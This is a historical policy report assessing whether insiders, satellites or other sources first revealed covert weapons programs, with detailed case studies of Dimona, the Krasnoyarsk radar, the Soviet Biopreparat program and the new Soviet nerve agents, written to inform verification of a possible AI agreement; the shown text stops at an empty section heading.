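# Whether Insiders or Technical Intelligence First Revealed Covert Weapons Programs

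## What counts as first revealing a program, and who counts as an insider

A covert weapons program is weapons work that a state hides from other states, whether or not a treaty forbids it. The best-known cases come from six states. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program after joining the treaty against such weapons. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and later took them apart. Libya bought centrifuge parts on a black market, and Iraq hid nuclear, chemical and biological work. Syria put a reactor inside an ordinary-looking building, and Iran built a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without announcing it. All of these programs eventually came to light through some mixture of people who talked, satellites and other technical collection, cargo searches, inspections and the governments' own announcements.

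How often insiders were the first to reveal a covert program matters because some designs for arms control treaties depend on scientists, technicians and other staff to report violations by their own government, and an international agreement on AI could do the same. If insiders gave the earliest warning in most past cases, protecting and encouraging them adds a good deal of security. If satellites or intercepted messages usually came first, the parties to an agreement that depended on staff would often learn of violations late or never.

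The designers of an agreement need a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. Existing remarks on the subject do not provide one. Henry Sokolski, in *Assessing the IAEA's Ability to Verify the NPT*, relays the sceptics' complaint that states that break their nuclear promises are found out "almost always by national intelligence agencies." The U.S. National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) says the surest way to locate a hidden store of warheads is a leak from someone who knows about it. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Statement on Behalf of Mordechai Vanunu*, regretted that few people besides Vanunu, an Israeli technician, had come forward in the 35 years after the main nuclear treaty took effect.

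These three claims could all be true, though they seem to conflict. An intelligence agency may get its information from a spy or a camera. The Academies were writing about stored warheads, which are much harder to see than a factory. Ellsberg meant people who speak out openly from conscience, which excludes anyone who reports secretly to a foreign service. Anyone counting cases has to settle these distinctions first.

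### The treaties and their inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members never to acquire them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts ten states that have made no such commitment under any treaty, namely those five and five others outside the NPT.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, compare the buildings with their plans and leave surveillance equipment behind. Because these checks cover what a state has declared, they can miss a secret plant, and after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had built one. The agency responded with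 the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens its right to information and access beyond declared nuclear facilities. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) counted 172 states without nuclear weapons that had full safeguards agreements and 124 states that had additional protocols in place, so at least 48 of the 172 were then under the older, narrower arrangement.

Even where the protocol applies, inspectors seldom begin without leads. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips, the IAEA adds the limited information it has gathered itself, and inspectors then investigate the suspect site. Baker's review found that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, while the system with additional protocols had no known major failure. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because few states are known to have tried a serious violation under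 the stronger system, and a violation that nobody noticed would not be counted.

No equivalent agency exists for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but its members never set up an inspectorate. A violation can therefore become known only through an intelligence service, an insider, an accident or the violator's own admission.

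After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM's inspectors worked until 1998, with much wider powers than ordinary safeguards allow. Hansen (2011), who spent three decades in American government service, including work on national intelligence estimates, writes in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that American agencies gave UNSCOM leads and that American intelligence officers took part in some inspections. Hans Blix, who led the successor commission, thought the officers' presence was unwise because it put the inspections' credibility at risk. Because agencies supplied leads, a find counted as the inspectors' may have begun with an agency, which may have learned of it from an agent.

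### Societal verification

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped to found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, gave the most developed argument for relying on insiders. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) defined societal verification as monitoring compliance with treaties, and detecting attempts to violate them, by non-technological means. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), by the organizers of a Princeton workshop, traces the idea, which is older than the term, to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, another veteran of the bomb project. It describes how Cold War fears of spying, and then the arrival of spy planes and satellites, pushed the idea aside.

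Rotblat thought that a system that catches 90 to 95 percent of violations is good enough for most weapons, but not for a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few could blackmail the rest. He did not expect instruments to come close enough to certainty. But a nuclear program needs many people with specialized skills, any of whom could report it, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He therefore wanted the abolition treaty to make reporting a right and a civic duty, and to require each member to write that duty into its own law, so that telling an international body about a secret weapons project would no longer be treason.

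Rotblat collected earlier writers' proposals for encouraging people to report violations. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed that the UN pay rewards to informants and give them and their families asylum. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false. Lewis Bohn wanted every member state to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors. Rotblat was wary of cash rewards because he feared they would encourage false reports.

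Rotblat's evidence that people would report was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. Large majorities favored making it a duty to report secret attempts to build nuclear weapons, and at least half of respondents in each country said they would do so themselves. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84 percent compared with 69 percent for everyone else, but they made up only about 1.5 percent of the sample. Respondents were answering a hypothetical question at no risk to themselves, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat accepted the common view that reporting would probably not work in states with little respect for individual liberty. He replied that a government like Saddam Hussein's would have to admit monitoring offices if it joined such a treaty, which would make reporting easier, and that refusing to join would itself be a warning. None of the six governments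 with covert programs offered its citizens the conditions under which the poll was taken, though South Africa, where only a minority could vote, came closest.

No disarmament treaty has adopted the idea. Negotiators of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had a "Rotblat clause" before them but did not agree to it, according to the Princeton organizers. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft put forward by campaigners, would protect people who report suspected violations and give them a right of asylum, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Protecting Whistleblowers*. Nearly all the insiders in the historical record therefore acted without treaty protection, often at the risk of prison or death. A base rate drawn from their cases measures how often people talk under those conditions, and could understate how often they would report through a protected channel. Nobody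 has tried such a channel, so the size of the gap is a guess.

An inspectorate may also have difficulty using the reports it receives. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* draws on the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who called the IAEA's routine inspections a "police patrol" and reports from outside bodies a "fire alarm". According to Mitchell, fire alarms work only if potential informants can detect the activity and have more to gain than to lose by reporting it, and if the IAEA has the means and political authority to tell true alarms from false ones. Anonymity can make reporting safer, but it can also make false alarms harder to identify. The panel of arms control specialists thought many insiders would report only if they could stay anonymous, and welcomed software that might let them. Rotblat wanted the inspectorate to disregard anonymous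 reports because he worried about hoaxes and about governments deliberately flooding the system with false reports.

Rotblat's term "societal verification" also covers two rather different groups. Specialists in the relevant laboratories and industries can notice a colleague's unexplained change of job or an odd purchase of equipment, while members of the general public may notice trucks at night. The term has since widened, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* includes social media analysis and commercial satellite imagery. A researcher in Washington who studies satellite photographs of a foreign desert is taking part in societal verification in this wider sense, but she is not an insider, and her discovery is not evidence that a program's staff will disclose it.

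### First alert, confirmation and public disclosure

Often several sources can rightly be credited with revealing a program, because different ones raised the first suspicion, supplied the proof and brought it to public attention. This report counts these three steps separately.

The first alert is the earliest report that made an outside government suspect a specific program or site. A general belief that a state would like to have the bomb does not count. Hansen notes that intelligence services sometimes learn of such a desire before they see any sign of a program, and gives South Africa as an example. Evidence that nobody understood does not count either. In the spring of 1974, American analysts learned of drilling at Pokhran, India's test site, but took it for a search for water or perhaps oil, and India's nuclear test in May surprised them. According to some accounts that Hansen cites,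 satellites photographed unusual activity at the same site before India's 1998 tests, but analysts were slow to look at the pictures. Neither the drilling nor the photographs were a first alert under this definition.

A program is confirmed when an outside government or inspectorate has evidence strong enough to act on. A single person's alert may be wrong, whether or not that person is sincere. German intelligence ran an Iraqi informant, code-named "Curveball", who claimed to have conclusive evidence of Iraqi weapons programs. Doubts about him were never settled, yet Colin Powell included his claims in a presentation to the UN Security Council before the 2003 invasion. American officials acted without confirmation. Governments and inspectorates may confirm a program at different times. In April 2008 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that the United States and Israel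 had been slow to tell his agency of their concerns about Syria. Where the dates differ, the count uses the earlier one and also records the later one.

Public disclosure is when the program became publicly known. It can come decades after confirmation, since a government may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting its source.

The detection lag is the time from the start of the covert work to any one of these stages, so each program can have three lags. The start date is often as uncertain as the end date. Where historians disagree about when the work began or who knew first, the case is counted both ways and the result is given as a range.

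### The classes of source

| Source | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Insider | A person with authorized knowledge of a program, or of its suppliers, who chooses to tell outsiders. A *defector* leaves the country or the program and then tells. A *recruited agent* stays in place and reports secretly to a foreign intelligence service. An employee of a supplier may do either. |
| Exile group | An opposition organization abroad that passes on information whose original source is usually unknown. |
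| Technical intelligence | Information from satellites, reconnaissance aircraft, intercepted signals, environmental samples or computer intrusion, obtained without an insider's choice to tell. |
| Interdiction | Stopping and searching a shipment of weapons-related goods. |
| Inspection | What inspectors find through visits, measurements, audits of records and interviews. |
| Self-declaration | A government's own announcement of its secret program. |
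| Accident | An explosion, an outbreak of disease or a bystander's chance sighting. |

An insider is someone in the program who chooses to tell outsiders about it. If a foreign service breaks into a computer and copies a program's documents, the discovery is technical, because the people who wrote them did not choose to inform anyone. This is the right classification for judging an agreement that relies on staff to come forward, because a hacked archive is not evidence of whether they would. If an employee chose to supply the password or carry the files out, the insider gets the credit.

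Information from an interview can count as an inspection finding or as an insider's disclosure. The Academies note that the IAEA uses confidential interviews to resolve uncertainties. Someone who answers an inspector's questions with a government minder in the room has not chosen to reveal much. This report treats answers to routine questions as part of the inspection, and counts a scientist as an insider if they volunteer something the inspectors did not know to ask about.

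Exile groups are the class most likely to inflate the insiders' share. An Iranian opposition group, the Mojahedin-e Khalq, announced the existence of the Natanz plant in 2002, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported credible evidence that the group was passing on information that a foreign government had acquired. That government might have learned of the plant from a spy, a satellite or both. An exile group's report therefore counts as an insider's only when the original source is known to have been an insider. Otherwise it stays in its own class, and the effect of moving it to another class can be shown separately. The same caution applies to information that one intelligence service passes to another because, as Hansen points out, the recipient is a step removed from judging the source. Credit goes to the original source, and the entry is "unknown" if nobody outside can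 identify that source.

Governments rarely announce a secret program unprompted, and taking self-declarations at face value would credit them with revelations that outside evidence had forced. The count therefore credits a confession under pressure to whatever produced the pressure, such as a seized cargo, a defector's testimony, or a discrepancy found by inspectors. It reserves "self-declaration" for announcements made when no outside government had the evidence to force one. Because pressures have causes that could be traced back indefinitely, the count stops at the evidence that made further concealment pointless and enters anything earlier under first alert. Where the pressure was general, as with years of sanctions, and no particular evidence forced the admission, the case is counted both ways.

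Supply networks show why it is worth tracing a discovery back to its source. Hansen reports that in 2000 the CIA recruited a Swiss businessman to track and undermine the black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Information from him and his associates confirmed American suspicions about Iran and helped officials seize centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. The seizure itself was an interdiction, but it depended on a recruited agent inside a supplier, who may never have been inside either country's program. Both descriptions are accurate, and a table with a single column for how a program was revealed would have to omit one of them.

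### Strict and broad counts, programs and facilities

There are therefore two counts. The strict count includes a program only if an insider supplied the first alert. The broad count also includes programs in which an insider supplied necessary information, at the first alert or at confirmation, even if another source had raised the first suspicion. Information is necessary if, without it, outsiders would not have known at about the same date where to look and what they were looking at. Because this is a judgment about something that did not happen, people who have read the same documents will sometimes disagree. The strict count requires less judgment but understates insiders' contributions, since it leaves out cases in which a defector turned a vague suspicion into a list of buildings.

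Designers of an agreement need both counts. The strict count helps them judge whether the agreement could work without satellites and other technical collection, and the broad count helps them judge whether it could work without insiders. Neither count includes public disclosure, because some government usually knows about the program by then. Publicity can still force a reluctant government to act, and the case histories should record the cases where it did.

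Whether to count programs or facilities matters almost as much. The case for counting programs is that treaties forbid programs, and that facilities are not independent of one another. A defector who names ten sites in one afternoon would score ten to a satellite's one, though all ten came from a single decision to talk. The case for counting facilities is that governments may suspect a state for years and still not find the plant that matters. Different kinds of building are also open to different kinds of source. According to the Academies' study, satellites can readily identify purpose-built storage bunkers, but a house-sized building in an industrial estate could hold hundreds of warheads, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 meters, less with shielding. A count by program hides such differences.

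Programs are a better main unit to count than facilities, because facilities in one program share the same secrecy, staff and often the insider who exposed them. A state's nuclear, chemical and biological work counts as several programs if separate organizations ran it. Facilities are worth listing under each program, especially if one site was conspicuous and another was hidden.

### A trial run on Dimona

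Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, is outside the six cases, and Israel never joined the NPT. It is a good test of the rules because its story is so often told as one man's disclosure. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at the site, gave his account and photographs to a London newspaper, the *Sunday Times*. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2017), he felt "an obligation to tell the people of Israel" that a supposed research facility was producing plutonium for weapons. Israeli agents seized him and brought him back to Israel, where a court gave him a long sentence, eleven years of which he spent in solitary confinement. Three decades later, the president of the Federation of American Scientists and the physicist Frank von Hippel were still asking Israel to let him leave the country, in a letter the organization posted as *Israel Should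 Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*. They conceded that he had broken Israeli law, which he would not have done under Rotblat's clause.

Vanunu counts as an insider, and more specifically as a defector, but he was not the first to reveal Dimona. Construction began in about 1958 with French help. By December 1960 the United States government had concluded, partly from U-2 reconnaissance photographs, that the site was a reactor. Newspapers carried the story that month, and Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. By the mid-1970s American intelligence analysts had concluded that Israel had already made nuclear weapons.

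Under the rules above, the first alert about Dimona was technical and came within about two years of the start of construction. That entry would change if a human source turned out to have alerted the Americans to the site before the photographs did. Ben-Gurion's own declaration does not count as the first revelation, because he made it only after the Americans had found the reactor and the press had reported it. It was also untrue about the reactor's purpose, which is a reason not to treat an announcement as confirmation. Confirmation came in 1960 for the reactor and by the mid-1970s for the weapons. The strict count therefore does not credit insiders with revealing Dimona. On present knowledge, neither does the broad count, because Washington had reached its conclusion about the weapons a decade or more before Vanunu spoke.

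The answer is different if the test is public disclosure. The reactor became public in 1960, but detailed evidence of what Israel was making there emerged only in 1986, about 28 years after the start, and it came from an insider, Vanunu. Outside specialists raised their estimates of the Israeli arsenal as a result. Yet the Academies' study describes him as a technician who "claimed to have personal knowledge" of the work. Israel has never acknowledged its arsenal and no inspector has checked his account at the site, so it formally remains one man's claim, though specialists widely believe it.

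Counting by facility changes the result again. Aircraft could photograph the reactor at Dimona but not the underground plant for separating plutonium. The first alert about the reactor was technical. Vanunu supplied the detailed public evidence of the plant, and the date of the first alert about it depends on when a government first inferred from the reactor that such a plant must exist.

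## The Soviet biological, chemical and radar cases

At Dimona, aircraft could photograph the reactor, but the detailed evidence about the underground plant came from a technician. There was a similar contrast, on a larger scale, in what the Soviet Union hid in the 1970s and 1980s. A satellite found a giant radar in Siberia, a defecting institute director gave Britain a first-hand description of a network of laboratories that developed germ weapons, and a Moscow chemist wrote in a newspaper about a new family of nerve agents. Western governments already had suspicions about the germ weapons and the nerve agents when the two men spoke, so how much credit the men deserve depends on how strong those suspicions were.

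### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against each other's missiles. It also restricted where each country could put large early-warning radars, because these may also be able to direct interceptors toward incoming warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, early-warning radars had to stand on the periphery of a country and face outward. In that position they are of little use for defending the interior.

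In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-story radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern Soviet border. American analysts concluded that construction had been under way for several years and planning must have begun at least five years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The discovery was public by August 5, when the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) that the Reagan administration had kept silent about photographs from a "routine sweep" of the eastern Soviet Union.

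Soviet officials insisted that the station tracked objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms questions for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The National Security Archive has published the note in translation. In April 1987 a British defense magazine printed a Swedish commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American charge, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. Moscow let foreign visitors tour the site that year. In 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar while still denying any violation, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that building it had been "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

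Satellite photographs provided both the first alert and the confirmation, because they showed the radar's position and the direction it faced, the two things the treaty regulated. Shevardnadze's admission came six years later, when denial had long been pointless. But builders had worked on the enormous structure in open forest for several years before anyone in Washington noticed, and if the photographs did come from a routine sweep, nobody had been looking for it.

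### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and one early hint came from its own leadership. In a 1938 speech, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov declared that the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs against an aggressor. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought this a gross indiscretion. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked at military facilities. American forces captured two of these officers in 1945, and the two told them what they had learned, some of which was wrong.

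The Soviet work that violated the Biological Weapons Convention grew out of a later decision. The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969, and the two powers then negotiated the convention's final text, which they signed in April 1972. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), the Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971. The aim was to use genetic engineering to make germs hardier, more virulent, or resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. This report counts the program as starting in 1971–72. If it used 1928 instead, the first alert would be Voroshilov's speech, classified as an accidental self-declaration.

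A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat as cover for the new work. It was nominally civilian and passed for a state pharmaceutical agency. Its institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, studied bacteria. The one at Koltsovo in Siberia, later known as Vector, studied viruses, and others in Leningrad and Lyubuchany worked on formulations and the immune system. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The Ministry of Defense ran its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the military tested weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea.

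Leitenberg estimates that the program had 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the standard history he wrote with Zilinskas, gives the workforce as 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff.

Few of them officially knew what the work was for. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation describes layered cover stories. The "open legend", for the local population, was that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 percent of the work really was civilian. Staff with more access heard the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance learned that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, that was 30 people out of 4,200.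 Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that the official ignorance was largely a pretense and that even a very young employee would have understood the purpose. If he was right, far more than 30 people could have told outsiders, although most of them would have had little proof.

### What outsiders suspected before 1989

American suspicion began with photographs of an institute in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. In the 1970s, photo interpreters noticed its tall incinerator stacks, large cold stores, animal pens, sentries and double barbed-wire fences, according to *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a summary of declassified files by the document seller Paperless Archives. *US Rejects Soviet Anthrax Claim*, a press report in the CIA's files, adds that in 1975, the year the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, intelligence suggested the Soviet Union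 was expanding production at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk. The evidence was mostly satellite photographs. Officials considered it inconclusive and decided not to raise it with Moscow, partly to protect détente.

In the spring of 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first report in the West to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. The same month the CIA recorded a Soviet emigre's account of 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a biological warfare institute, but found too little evidence to attribute the deaths to illegal weapons. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defense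 minister had visited the city.

In March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies reviewed the evidence. Its findings, published as the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, attributed the outbreak to an accident at a military facility that had "long been suspected" of research on biological warfare. The committee thought it highly probable that the facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented. It agreed that the accident pointed to stocks of biological agents, but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them. The Soviet government said that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

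Most informants at this stage were outside the program. They were emigres repeating rumors, or acquaintances of doctors; in one case, two dentists had heard the story from friends who were doctors in Sverdlovsk. They count as bystanders to an accident. The first alert is therefore credited to satellites, in 1975 or earlier, or to the accident if the earlier photographs are too vague to count. An insider would get the credit only if one had spoken before 1975, which is possible. A 1992 State Department file contains a memorandum whose writer had spent years collecting accounts from former Soviet citizens who had worked in the program since the 1970s. The diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, the best-known early defector with information about the treaty, left in 1978, too late to change the result.

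### The Sverdlovsk plume

Suspicion then stalled for a decade, largely because Matthew Meselson, a respected Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of banning biological weapons, doubted the American explanation. The CIA had asked him to examine the evidence, and he distrusted the agencies' sources, who were mostly relaying what Soviet doctors had said. An American professor who had been living in the city told Meselson that he had noticed nothing unusual. Investigators, including Meselson, also failed to substantiate Washington's charge that Soviet allies had sprayed a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In April 1988, Soviet scientists presented the tainted-meat explanation at meetings Meselson arranged in the United States, and he called it "completely plausible".

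He reached the site in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team saw autopsy slides showing damage between the lungs characteristic of inhaled anthrax. On that visit and another in August 1993, the team used interviews, lists and documents to map where the victims had been, then compared the map with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the city's southern limit. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. People had kept falling ill for nearly two months, which had led American analysts to suppose that later victims ate infected meat. Studies from the 1950s, which researchers had since rediscovered, offered a simpler explanation because they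 indicated that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

The map settled where the anthrax had come from, but the amount remained in dispute. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram had been released. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public report of 1986, had put the amount at up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times more. The difference matters because the convention allows small quantities of germs for research on defenses, and a gram could have come from such work. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Even physical evidence gathered on site with Russian cooperation could not show whether the laboratory had broken the convention. People who had worked in the Soviet program answered that question by describing industrial production of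 anthrax, and they also reported that a maintenance crew had failed to replace a filter.

### Pasechnik

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad. In October 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but most accounts, including those of British officials, put it in the autumn.)

Christopher Davis, who worked on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, said in the FRONTLINE interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues were already "firmly of the opinion" that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail and nothing firm about weapons, and academics had criticized intelligence staffs for their claims. Pasechnik let them substantiate those claims.

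Pasechnik also changed what British analysts believed about the purpose of the Soviet program. They had debated whether the Soviet Union wanted germs for the battlefield or for attacks on whole populations. The first message Davis saw from the debriefing pointed to a large strategic element centered on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. Pasechnik described a network that had worked without interruption since the early 1970s, much of it under civilian cover, and was engineering new pathogens.

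He counts as a defector and gets credit for the confirmation, which came about 18 years after the 1971 decision. Davis's account is unusually direct evidence for this, because he was an official who had already been arguing the case and might have been expected to say that his side already had the proof. It is still one official's recollection, and he had an interest in showing that his earlier warnings had been right.

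### Protests, visits and Yeltsin's admission

Britain and the United States kept the news to themselves. Asked in Parliament on March 30, 1990, about Soviet chemical and biological weapons, a British defense minister said only that the Soviet Union had stated that it complied with the convention, according to Hansard's *chemical and biological weapons*. Hoffman (2010), who obtained a Soviet deputy minister's notes of the meeting, reports in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that the two countries' ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on May 14. Leitenberg puts the first protest in mid-March.

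Soviet officials had expected something like this and had decided to keep lying. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, later known as Ken Alibek, brought the draft reply to the Foreign Ministry. Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, though Leitenberg concludes from Politburo papers that Gorbachev certainly knew of it.

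The protests led to limited inspections. In January 1991 a small British and American team spent two weeks visiting four Biopreparat institutes, including Pasechnik's former workplace. Their hosts had had months to clean up. At Obolensk, Davis entered a dark steel chamber, and his hosts said the light was broken. When a colleague passed him a flashlight, a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go. The chamber's inner door had heavy dents like those explosive tests would leave, but the hosts said workmen had made them with a hammer. At Koltsovo the visitors saw sophisticated test chambers, and when they asked about smallpox, the tour stopped for about an hour while their hosts made telephone calls. The team found nothing that could prove a violation by itself, but left more suspicious than before. Without Pasechnik, they would have had little reason to choose these four institutes or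 to distrust what they saw there.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, made the public admission. He had been Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the American accusations were right, and that spring he said so in the Russian press. In April he decreed an end to the program. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced the admission, so under the rule for confessions under pressure, the credit goes to Pasechnik.

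Alibek left in the fall of 1992, after Yeltsin had spoken, so his defection does not change the date when the program was first revealed. He had far wider knowledge than Pasechnik because he had helped to run the whole organization, and his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Some of his later claims remain doubtful, including his public accounts of germ warheads for the SS-18, an intercontinental missile. According to the University of Maryland presentation, this claim is missing from his debriefings, and American intelligence agencies do not believe such a weapon existed. Leitenberg found no evidence of one and concludes that the weapons the Soviet Union did have could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska. A defector can be right that a program exists and wrong about some of its weapons, so investigators need other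 sources even when they have a good insider.

### Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

No treaty banned states from making or owning chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. The Soviet Union announced in 1987 that it had stopped producing them, but it hid a new generation of nerve agents that its chemists had worked on since the 1970s.

British officials had heard something about this. According to The Independent's report on declassified files, Margaret Thatcher received a secret briefing about a new Soviet substance able to defeat every NATO respirator. The briefing included the sentence "We are convinced that a new and serious CW threat exists." Nobody has made the source of that information public, so the first alert belongs under "unknown".

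The public learned of the agents from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed them. His job had been to keep foreign spies from detecting traces of the institute's work in the surrounding air and water. Few people noticed his first article, published in a Moscow newspaper in 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a more powerful nerve agent and that the work had continued while Russia's diplomats were negotiating a ban. Mirzayanov feared that the treaty would not cover the new agents, because its lists of controlled chemicals did not include them.

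The security service arrested him that October, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. He was held in prison and under house arrest, and his closed trial began in early 1994. Scientists and human rights groups abroad campaigned for him, and the authorities dropped the case that March. He later moved to the United States. He was arrested three years after Shevardnadze had presented openness about past violations as Soviet policy, and under a president who had just admitted to the germ program.

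Mirzayanov clearly supplied the public disclosure, but it is harder to say who provided confirmation. If the British briefing rested on solid evidence, confirmation came in the 1980s from a source that remains unknown. German newspapers and broadcasters reported in 2018 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s, which would mean an insider supplied the first physical proof.

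### Buildings and laboratories

The violation at Krasnoyarsk was a large radar in a prohibited location, which anyone with a good photograph and a map could check, but whether a program violates the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose. The treaty permits germs for vaccines and protective research and prohibits them when no peaceful purpose justifies the type or quantity. Vaccine makers and weapon makers both use fermenters and incubators, and can work in identical buildings. The best evidence of purpose was in the production "recipe" books that the KGB guarded at each institute and in the memories of people with the highest clearance, and satellites could not reveal either source.

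As Davis pointed out, Biopreparat's civilian cover made its work harder to find by moving it out of recognizable military sites. It also gave the hosts an excuse when inspectors arrived, because they could say that a room held commercial secrets. The reserve plants could stand idle for years, so there might be no shipments, waste or unusual activity to notice. New nerve agents are similarly hard to detect, because a chemist can develop one in an ordinary laboratory and test it in small amounts.

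Satellite images of fences and animal pens did draw attention to Sverdlovsk. The 1975 list named two military institutes and a production site, Omutninsk, but none of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. Overhead photography was good at finding sites that looked military or industrial but often missed research that looked civilian.

Having insiders did not make discovery quick either. The germ program employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 18 years passed before one of its senior staff reached the West. This was partly because few of them could travel and partly because of what the authorities told them. KGB officers briefed scientists that the United States was running its own offensive program, and the newspaper *Pravda* reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that said what it banned. Biopreparat's scientists later claimed that nobody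 had told them about the convention. Rotblat's scheme depends on citizens knowing what their country has promised, and a government that controls the press can keep that from them.

The coding of the three cases is as follows.

| Activity | Start | First alert | Confirmation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Planning by 1978 | Satellite, July 1983 | Satellite, July 1983 | August 1983, from the satellite photographs |
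| Biological program | 1971–72 | Satellite, 1975 or earlier; otherwise the accident, 1979 | Defector (Pasechnik), 1989–90 | Forced admission (Yeltsin), 1992 |
| New nerve agents | 1970s | Unknown source, 1980s | Unknown source, 1980s; otherwise an insider, 1990s | Insider (Mirzayanov), 1992 |

On the strict count, insiders get no credit for the radar or the biological program, and the nerve agent case is undecided. The broad count adds the biological program, on the judgment that Pasechnik's information was necessary. The program might have come out by 1992 without any defector, since Russian journalists were writing about the Sverdlovsk accident by August 1990 and Yeltsin had his own reasons to expose the military's lies. But Yeltsin would then have been speaking to governments that could not check his claims and barely understood the civilian half of the network. Even a two-year delay is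 long enough to count Pasechnik's information as necessary.

### Russia's program today

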